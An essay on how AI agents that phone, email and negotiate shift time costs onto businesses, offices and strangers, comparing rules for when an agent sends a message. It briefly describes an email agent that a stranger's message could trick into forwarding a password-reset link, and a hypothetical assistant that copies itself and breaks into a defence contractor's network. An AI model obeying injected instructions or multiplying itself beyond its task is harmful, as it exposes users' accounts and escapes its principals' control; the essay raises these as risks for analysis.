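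A restaurant loses far more from a no-show than from the time spent on the call. It can protect itself by asking for a deposit. Gemini can't give out a card number during a call, so the customer has to decide whether they want the table enough to pay. Charging people who cancel is harder. Barmann reports that restaurants that try it can receive emails several pages long, written as if by a lawyer, that question the fee and demand a refund.

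Businesses can opt out of Gemini's calls but, as with marketing email, other companies can still contact them. Opting out also turns away diners whose agents would have booked correctly. Strauss can probably do without those bookings, since his restaurant recently won a national award, but a new restaurant with empty tables needs them.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This gives Meta a reason to favour calls that lead to sales, but calls that lead nowhere still cost it very little. A charge for each call would discourage those calls more effectively. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar system from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge automated visitors for access. If garages could charge agents $2 a call, phoning ten of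 them would cost $20, and most agents would stop after two or three. A garage could refund the $2 to anyone who became a customer.

### A public office with a fixed budget

A benefits office can't raise its prices or hire more staff when calls increase. Suppose it can answer 200 calls a day and 300 people want to get through, so 100 give up. If everyone is equally patient, each has a 67% chance of reaching someone.

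Now 60 of the 300 callers send agents, which never hang up. All 60 get through. The other 240 compete for the remaining 140 places, so their chance of getting through falls to 58%. The office answers as many calls as before, so the agents have shifted the burden of waiting to other callers and none of it to the office.

That may still be an improvement if the 60 are people who couldn't wait because they were ill or at work. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether letting Muse call on someone's behalf might count as a reasonable adjustment, a change that British equality law requires services to make for disabled people. If it does, the office can't simply refuse all agents. He also worries that people will abuse the law to get their agents through.

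The office could instead take everyone's number and call them back. It would still have to leave 100 people until another day, but it could base that choice on need rather than on how long people can stay on hold.

### When another agent answers

Chetan proposes that businesses use their own agents to answer the incoming ones. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request.

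Suppose the shop has an agent too. It finds the purchase, checks the date and model against the policy, and pays the refund. The customer spends a few seconds approving the request, and nobody at the shop reads anything.

Before paying, the shop's agent also has to check that the Dot is acting for that customer. *Your next customer may be an AI agent* (Wilson, 2026) points out that recognising an agent doesn't establish that it has the customer's permission. Walmart lets authorised agents in through its own gateway, while some companies block outside agents for fear of fraud.

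Some requests will still need a person. For example, the cheaper television may have a slightly different model number. If the shop's agent refuses and the Dot objects, an employee has to read the whole exchange to find out which is right.

The table compares the costs of handling these requests in a hypothetical case where 1,000 customers could claim. Only 100 of them used to notice the lower price and ask, whereas agents ask for all 1,000. Staff need 10 minutes for an ordinary request and 20 for one that two agents have already argued about. Each agent uses ten cents' worth of computing per request.

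| | People ask, staff answer | Agents ask, staff answer | Agents ask, an agent answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests that reach staff | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Staff time | $500 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Computing, both sides | $0 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | $500 | $5,100 | $1,200 |

The answering agent removes most of the work that the Dots added, though the shop's staff still do twice as much as they did originally. But the refunds matter far more to the shop than the work of handling claims, because they rise from $30,000 to $300,000 if every claim is valid. The shop could probably afford its policy only because few customers used it, and may now withdraw it.

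Mistakes can also cost more than handling the requests. If the shop's agent refuses 20 valid claims and nobody challenges the refusals, customers lose $6,000, which is five times the cost of processing all 1,000 requests. The shop sets its agent's rules and has little reason to fix this, because each wrongful refusal saves it $300.

The computing may not stay cheap either, even though models are getting more efficient. OpenAI told reporters that its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent in a negotiation is limited by computing rather than time. In a dispute over $300, spending another $5 on computing pays off if it raises the chance of winning by more than 1.7 percentage points. If both sides spend the $5 and the effects cancel out, they have wasted $10 between them.

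More computing also can't supply facts that neither agent has. Restaurant owners in New York now use AI to answer complaints written by chatbots, according to an Israeli news article, *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* ("Arguing about a meal that neither of them tasted") (אדלסון, 2026). If a diner complains that she waited an hour for her table, somebody still has to ask the staff who worked that night.

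### Letting an agent read the post

People can also use agents to handle their own email. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software site martinfowler.com, describes people whose agents read every message, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others by themselves. This could save far more time than a spam filter, because the agent also handles messages that deserve an answer.

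Anyone can write to the agent, so one that can also see private information and send email might obey a stranger who asks it to forward a password-reset link. The essay describes a safer arrangement in which the agent can read email but has no internet connection, and leaves its drafts in a text file for a person to check. But if an agent turns 100 emails into 20 drafts that take 30 seconds each to check, its owner still spends ten minutes on them, plus any time needed to look for important messages among the other 80.

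Like a spam filter, the agent can also harm people by wrongly ignoring their messages. These are likely to be people with unusual requests, because an agent recognises familiar types of message more reliably. It may be more likely to ignore a resident reporting a strange smell near a gas main than a salesman whose own agent has learned which messages get through.

### When only one side has an agent

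If only the customer has an agent, the business's staff spend time handling its calls. A small business can buy an answering agent, but its customers may dislike it. Selvam (2026) reports in *An AI-Powered Ninja Turtle Call Bot Leaves a Pizzeria Shell Shocked* that a pizzeria called Cowabunga! Pizza Pies received many negative reviews after customers complained about its Ninja Turtle call bot. A shop that depends on regulars may do better to have staff answer the phone, even if some calls come from agents.

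If only the company has an agent, the customer alone spends time on the exchange. With the old queue, the company at least had to pay an employee to listen once the customer got through. An agent can refuse a claim ten times for about a dollar of computing, while a customer who spends five minutes on each attempt loses $25 of time. Free agents such as Gemini reduce this imbalance for people who use them. Someone who doesn't use one, or whose problem an agent can't describe, needs to reach an employee. But the company saves money by employing fewer people, so it may save the most by making them hard to reach.

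## What an agent should count before it sends

An agent that writes to a landlord, a buyer or a maintainer usually has no instructions from its principal about how much of the recipient's time it may use. It could ignore that time, as a self-interested sender would, or send a message only if the combined benefits to the principal and the recipient exceed their combined costs. It could also follow a simpler rule that requires it to know less about the recipient.

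### Four possible rules

Under a loyalty rule, the agent does whatever its principal wants within the law. This makes the agent predictable and lets lawmakers, rather than software companies, decide which messages are unacceptable. But many of the laws were written when writing to someone took effort, so they allow a great deal, as American spam law does.

Under a weighing rule, the agent also counts what the message is worth to recipients and how much effort they need to deal with it. This is the only rule under which the agent aims directly at the best overall result. It can even favour sending a message that the principal wouldn't have bothered with, such as the report of a blocked drain. The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate things that only the recipient knows.

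A permission rule lets an agent contact people only if they have agreed to it or their published rules allow it. Sage gave its agents a rule like this after Rob Pike complained. Recipients know better than any sender how much of their attention a message takes, which is a good case for letting them decide. Anyone can also check afterwards whether the agent followed the rule. But most people have never published any rules, and an agent that treats silence as a refusal can't write to them.

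Finally, a checking rule requires the agent to verify, before it sends anything, whatever it can verify with less effort than the recipient could. This seldom conflicts with what the principal wants, because few people want to send a false claim or an invented citation. But the rule does not stop accurate messages that nobody wants.

The choice between these rules is partly a choice between clear instructions and judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, says that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but often fail to anticipate the situation at hand. The permission rule has these strengths and this weakness, while the weighing rule has roughly the opposite ones.

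### Four messages to test them on

In the first example, an agent suspects a vulnerability in an open-source library. The flaw has a 5% chance of being real, and the agent's principal would like the credit for finding it. Under the loyalty rule, the agent reports it immediately because a wrong report does the principal no harm. The weighing rule might seem to give the same answer. If reporting a real flaw is worth $10,000 to the library's users, the report is worth $500 on average, and checking it takes only $120 worth of the maintainers' time.

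But the agent may be able to test the flaw itself. The table compares the two approaches for 100 suspected flaws, assuming a test costs $3 and is always right.

| | Report everything | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 5 | 5 |
| Sender's computing | $0 | $300 |
| Maintainers' checking | $12,000 | $600 |
| Total cost | $12,000 | $900 |

An agent that compares only sending with not sending will miss the better option, which is to check first. If it included that option, it would do what the checking rule requires. Under the permission rule, the agent would look up the project's security policy. That usually helps, but in July 2026 the agent would have had to wait until August to report a curl vulnerability, however serious it was.

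The second message is a complaint to a landlord from a tenant whose heating has been off for four days. All four rules should allow it, but the weighing rule can go wrong. Suppose the repair costs the landlord $400 and is worth $300 to the tenant. An agent that added everything up would not send the complaint, even though the landlord owes her the repair. The agent should therefore count the time he spends understanding the complaint, but not the cost of the repair. For the same reason, a landlord can't escape his duties by publishing a rule against complaints.

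The checking rule is the most useful here. The tenant knows when the heating failed and can photograph the thermostat. Her agent can find the right clause in the lease and check that any law it plans to cite exists. One page with these facts takes the landlord less time to read than seven pages of legal threats, and will probably get the heating fixed sooner.

Suppose a software company wants to email 10,000 managers, whose reading time is worth $2,500 in total. Under the loyalty rule, its agent emails everyone the law allows. Under the weighing rule, it goes ahead if it expects even one sale worth $5,000, although the other 9,999 managers lose time for nothing. Checking would remove managers who have changed jobs or whose companies already use the product, but the remaining emails could be accurate and still unwelcome. Only the permission rule reliably protects the managers, but following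 it means giving up the sale.

The last message is a thank-you note to a programmer. There is little to check except whether she wrote the software. As with the email to Rob Pike, the note's value depends mostly on who is thanking her. If a user dictates two sentences and the agent corrects the spelling, the programmer still receives that user's thanks. If the user only says "thank someone", she receives very little. A strict permission rule would block both notes, including the one she might enjoy. The agent's best option is probably to ask the user to write the two sentences.

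| | Loyalty | Weighing | Permission | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | Report it now | Test it, then report it if real | Follow the project's policy | Test it, then report it if real |
| Complaint | Send it at any length | Send a short version | Send it, as the lease allows | Send it with dates and evidence |
| Sales email | Email everyone the law allows | Email likely buyers | Email those who agreed | Email a corrected list |
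| Thank-you note | Send it | Have the user write it | Send it only if invited | Send it once the facts are right |

No single rule does well on all four. The checking rule is the best default because it requires the least knowledge of other people and puts little burden on the principal. It has to be supplemented for accurate messages that nobody asked for. For advertising, requiring permission seems better than weighing, since a seller will nearly always overestimate how much people want to hear from it. When the principal is claiming something they are owed, loyalty to the principal should count most.

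### Who can check most cheaply

The checking rule resembles an idea from accident law. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that one way to reduce the total cost of accidents is to make whoever could avoid them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for them. Suppose a $5 guard on a machine would prevent injuries that workers could otherwise avoid only by working at half speed. If the manufacturer has to pay for the injuries, it will fit the guard, without anyone having to decide who was morally at fault.

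An agent's principal is often the cheapest cost avoider for false claims, but not always. Let k_s be what a check costs the sender, k_r what it costs the recipient, and π the share of messages that pass. A recipient who doesn't trust the sender will check the surviving messages again. The sender's check then reduces the total cost only if

k_s + πk_r < k_r, or k_s < (1 − π)k_r.

If maintainers spend $120 checking each report and only 5% of reports are right, it is worth spending up to $114 per report to weed out the false ones before sending. If 95% are right, it is worth spending only up to $6, because the maintainers will recheck nearly every report anyway. A sender can therefore waste money on checking even if it checks for less than the recipient would.

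The sender can avoid this duplication by including evidence that shortens the recipient's check. If a demonstration reduces the maintainers' work from $120 to $30 per report, the sender can justify spending up to $91.50 per report on the check and the demonstration, even if 95% of reports pass the check. The researchers in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot similarly confirmed each flaw and worked out a fix before telling the maintainers.

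Some facts are easier for the recipient to supply. A maintainer knows which features she wants in her project, while an agent can only guess. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the original idea in 1972 by asking who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. For questions about a project's plans, that is the maintainer, who can write the answer down once for everybody.

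She also has to put it where agents will find it. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, which receives many agent-written pull requests, first tried better guidelines and a wiki for contributors. These made no difference because the agents didn't look for them. The project then put instruction files beside the code they governed, where agents read them automatically. It also warned agents that it would close any pull request that ignored its template, and built a tool to do so. The agents started following the template before the project had used the tool.

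AutoGPT's template asks for a test plan and mentions testing the change. That mention triggers further instructions that lead the contributor's agent to run the program and try the new code. Nicholas Tindle, one of AutoGPT's engineers, says the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work. Instead it gets ones that work but don't fit its plans. The contributors pay for the computing, which Tindle welcomes.

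This is one engineer's account, on the blog of a company that sells coding agents, and AutoGPT is friendlier to agents than most projects. But the method takes little effort for other projects to try. It combines permission with checking, since the recipient decides what to check and the sender does the checking.

The AutoGPT project had an agent comment on every failed automated test, then turned the comments off because they became noise.

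### Why one message is the wrong unit

A single email that takes 30 seconds to read costs its recipient 25 cents, which hardly seems worth an agent's consideration. Now suppose an agent has 10 million users and sends one extra email a week for each of them. The recipients spend

10,000,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000,000 seconds ≈ 83,000 hours

a week reading these emails. That is the working time of about 2,080 full-time employees, worth $2.5 million a week.

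The emails may be worth it. If one in ten saves its recipient $3, the benefit is $3 million a week. But no single user has a reason to find out, and none could noticeably change the total by sending fewer emails. The company that develops the agent can change it. If its model wrote emails that took 20 seconds to read instead of 30, recipients would save almost 28,000 hours a week.

Copies of a model in similar situations also tend to err in the same direction. When 1,000 people judge whether a message is worth sending, some are too optimistic and others too cautious, so their errors partly cancel out. Suppose the average email takes 25 cents of reading time and is worth 15 cents to sender and recipient combined, after the cost of writing it, but every copy of the model estimates that value at 30 cents. All 10 million copies send one, and together they cause a net loss of $1 million a week.

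Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model generation have the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes compound. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given request and choose its response as a policy for all of them. That advice is mainly about which requests are safe to help with, but it applies just as well to outgoing messages. An agent could ask what would happen if every copy with a similar task sent a similar email.

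Thinking about policies can also reveal better options. If 5,000 people's agents each phone a chain of pharmacies to ask whether it opens on a public holiday, and each call takes two minutes, staff spend 167 hours repeating the same answer. One call would be enough if the agents could share the answer. A single user can't arrange this, but their agent's developer could, as long as the answer contained nothing private.

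Whether the copies count as one agent or many is a separate question that matters for enforcing limits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The resulting group of agents breaks into a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which agent was responsible. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to trace every action to a human principal. They propose legal entities, owned by people and run by AI systems, that would have to attach a digital certificate to each legally recognised action.

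Recipients need some of the same information. A limit of two messages per agent doesn't protect them if the agent can create 17 more agents, so the limit has to apply to the principal. A trusted intermediary could confirm that two messages came from the same person without telling the recipient who it is, which would preserve some privacy for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### When one organisation pays for both sides

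A company whose agents interrupt its own staff has a reason to count the interruptions, because it pays for the staff as well as the agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) calculates how it should count them. In the paper's model, one person oversees several agents, each working on its own task and missing one piece of information. For example, an agent buying parts may not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. It can search old orders for the answer or ask the manager, and it can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

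The company pays for each period of delay, each search, each question that interrupts the manager and each answer the manager gives. It wants the lowest expected total. Let p be the probability that the old orders contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

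This falls with each failure, because the agent has more reason to think the answer isn't there.

Suppose p is 80% and α is 50%. The first search then has a 40% chance of success, and the next four have chances of 33%, 25%, 17% and 10%. An interruption costs $1, an answer $4, a period of delay 50 cents and a search ten cents. Assume that the manager is always available and the agent has no other work. Asking costs $5.50, including a period of delay. A search costs 60 cents, including the delay, and saves $5.50 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 11%. The agent should therefore search up to four times before it asks. It will find the answer itself in three cases out of four, and the average cost falls from $5.50 to $2.76.

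If the company left out the manager's time, asking would appear to cost only 50 cents, less than a single search, so the agent would always ask. An agent that writes to strangers has the same problem, because nobody has included the strangers' time in its calculation.

An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner than an idle agent would, because it can carry on with that work while it waits for the manager, whereas searching would take it away from the work. If it later finds the answer itself, it can withdraw the question, so the manager has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

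Agents that share a manager also delay each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone a sales report should use and the other to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. They prove that no policy that evaluates each task separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the tasks that need the manager.

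An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly only for each single task and each pair. They call the difference between a pair's cost and the sum of the two separate costs the "pairwise price of shared attention." It measures how much the tasks delay each other by sharing the manager. Their method uses these prices to estimate the cost of each plan for the whole group. The method is optimal when at most two questions remain unresolved. When only the manager can supply the missing answers, the cost of the plan it chooses is at most twice the optimum.

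In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged only 0.07% above the optimum. It was 18% to 31% below the cost of three common rules for deciding when to ask. Wang and colleagues also tried the method with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. The agents completed every task correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

The model assumes that the company knows all the probabilities, that the manager's answers are always right, and that one controller makes every decision. The last assumption is the hardest to apply to messages between strangers, because nobody decides which of the 50 agents writing to a maintainer should go first or which should keep searching.

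### Workslop

Even inside a company, senders often ignore their colleagues' time. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University published a survey in *Harvard Business Review* about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they got at work.

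Recipients also said they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers used recipients' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month per person affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. Afterwards, 42% of recipients regarded the senders as less trustworthy.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Someone who receives ten documents and messages each working day gets about 200 a month, and 15.4% of those is 31. At nearly two hours each, they would take about 60 hours, so a cost of $186 works out to about $3 an hour. Respondents may have given the time for the worst examples they remembered, or counted only substantial documents. They also had to guess whether AI had written the work, and the survey doesn't show how much time they used to lose to bad work by people. The survey is therefore better evidence that workslop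 annoys people than of how much time or money they lose to it.

Still, sharing an employer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an employee uses AI to finish a report in ten minutes instead of three hours, and two coworkers then spend two hours each working out what it means. The employee saves almost three hours, but the company loses more than an hour overall. In Wang and colleagues' model, the controller would count the coworkers' four hours. A real company would have to count them deliberately, for example by asking the people who use a report how much work it saved them.

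### What developers tell their models

Most agents run on models from a few companies, so these companies' instructions can affect far more messages than any user's settings. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals from the other people it deals with, but says Claude should still care about those other people's wellbeing. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect everyone else. It also says a good professional doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

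The emails that falsely claimed Heifer's endorsement clearly fall short of this standard. An accurate but unwanted email is harder to judge. The constitution does count the time lost when Claude pauses a long task to wait for a person's answer, and it encourages Claude to keep working productively in the meantime. But that passage is about delays to the principal's work, and the passages on third parties don't mention the time a stranger spends reading.

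OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Its five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A recipient's time could come under any of these phrases, but it isn't explicitly mentioned in them.

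OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asked models to weigh side effects by how much their principals would care about them, which gives little protection to a stranger whose time the principal doesn't value. In the new version, controlling and communicating side effects is a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

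Under another new instruction, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This would have applied to the AI Village if its agents had all run on OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz asks why the instruction covers only side effects when direct effects matter too. This is a good question to ask about email, because the time someone spends reading a message is a direct effect of sending it.

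Both documents therefore go further than the loyalty rule and come closest to the weighing rule, but neither describes exactly what the models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that already runs before a Dot acts, and rules that users can set for what it may do. These controls mainly protect the user. Developers could extend the check to account for recipients' time by having it estimate how long a message will take to read, multiply that by the number of recipients, and show the user the total before a large mailing goes out.

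### Objections to restraint

An agent can roughly estimate how much of a burden a message will be, because it knows how long the message is, how many people will get it and whether they will have to reply. It can't know the exact burden on each recipient, since the same email may take a few seconds from someone who is bored and interrupt a surgeon between operations. But a rough estimate is often enough. If the burden of a mailing on its recipients is six times its total benefit, an agent that underestimates the burden by half will still correctly decide not to send it.

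Errors about a message's benefits are more worrying. Binksmith found that the Village's agents often overestimated how much their messages would help, and a principal who wants a message sent won't usually correct them. This is a reason to rely on recipients' published rules where they exist, and to be more suspicious of an agent's estimate as the number of recipients grows. It isn't a reason to ignore the attention a message takes from recipients, because ignoring it means estimating it at zero.

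Another objection is that considerate senders will lose to inconsiderate ones. Suppose 100 firms each email a buyer once a week, and she has time to read 40 of them, chosen at random. Each firm has a 40% chance that she reads its email. The table shows what happens if some firms start sending three a week.

| | Chance that she reads at least one email from the firm |
|---|---|
| Every firm sends one | 40% |
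| One firm sends three, the others one | 78% for the firm that sends three |
| Every firm sends three | 35% |
| One firm sends one, the others three | 13% for the firm that sends one |

Each firm does better by sending three emails, whatever the others do, but when they all send three, they end up worse off than when each sent one. One firm's restraint doesn't help the buyer either, who spends 20 minutes reading 40 emails in every case. So the objection is right about competitive messages such as sales emails and job applications, where limits work only if they apply to everyone, through the law, an email provider or the recipient's own rules. A developer whose model writes for half the firms can also do much more than any one of them, although some of its customers may switch to a less restrained model.

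Competition matters much less for other messages. A tenant who sends a short complaint isn't competing with anybody, and nobody else gains if a user decides not to send a thank-you note. Careful checking can even give a sender an advantage over competitors. Stenberg, for example, is happy to work with Aisle because skilled people stand behind its reports.

People may also object that an agent owes its loyalty to its principal, but loyalty does not require human representatives to do everything a client wants. A lawyer may not make a claim she knows to be baseless, however much her client would gain from the delay. Still, people would not want a representative who secretly worked for the other side as well. A tenant who thinks her agent has softened her complaint to spare the landlord would be right to stop using it.

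The agent can avoid most of the problem by being open with the user. It can show the tenant a one-page version, explain that it is quicker to read, and let her choose the seven pages if she still wants them. OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, takes a similar approach when a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise the possibility and help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The user should usually have the last word on a single lawful message. The developer has a stronger case for refusing when there are 10,000 messages, because the user is deciding how 10,000 other people spend their time.

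The last objection is that caution will suppress messages people would have wanted. Suppose a message takes 25 cents' worth of time to read, and a useful one saves its recipient $20. Recipients as a group then benefit if more than one message in 80 is useful. A strict permission rule would block all these messages, and nobody would complain, because people don't know about the helpful messages they never received. The rule would also favour people who already have contacts.

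How cautious an agent should be about sending a message therefore depends on what the recipient would lose without it. A resident who smells gas near a main should report it even if she is probably wrong, and her agent shouldn't make her gather evidence first. When a message is less urgent, the agent can often keep most of the benefit by sending two sentences and offering to send the rest. If reading those two sentences takes five seconds instead of 30, one useful message in 480 is enough to justify sending them all.
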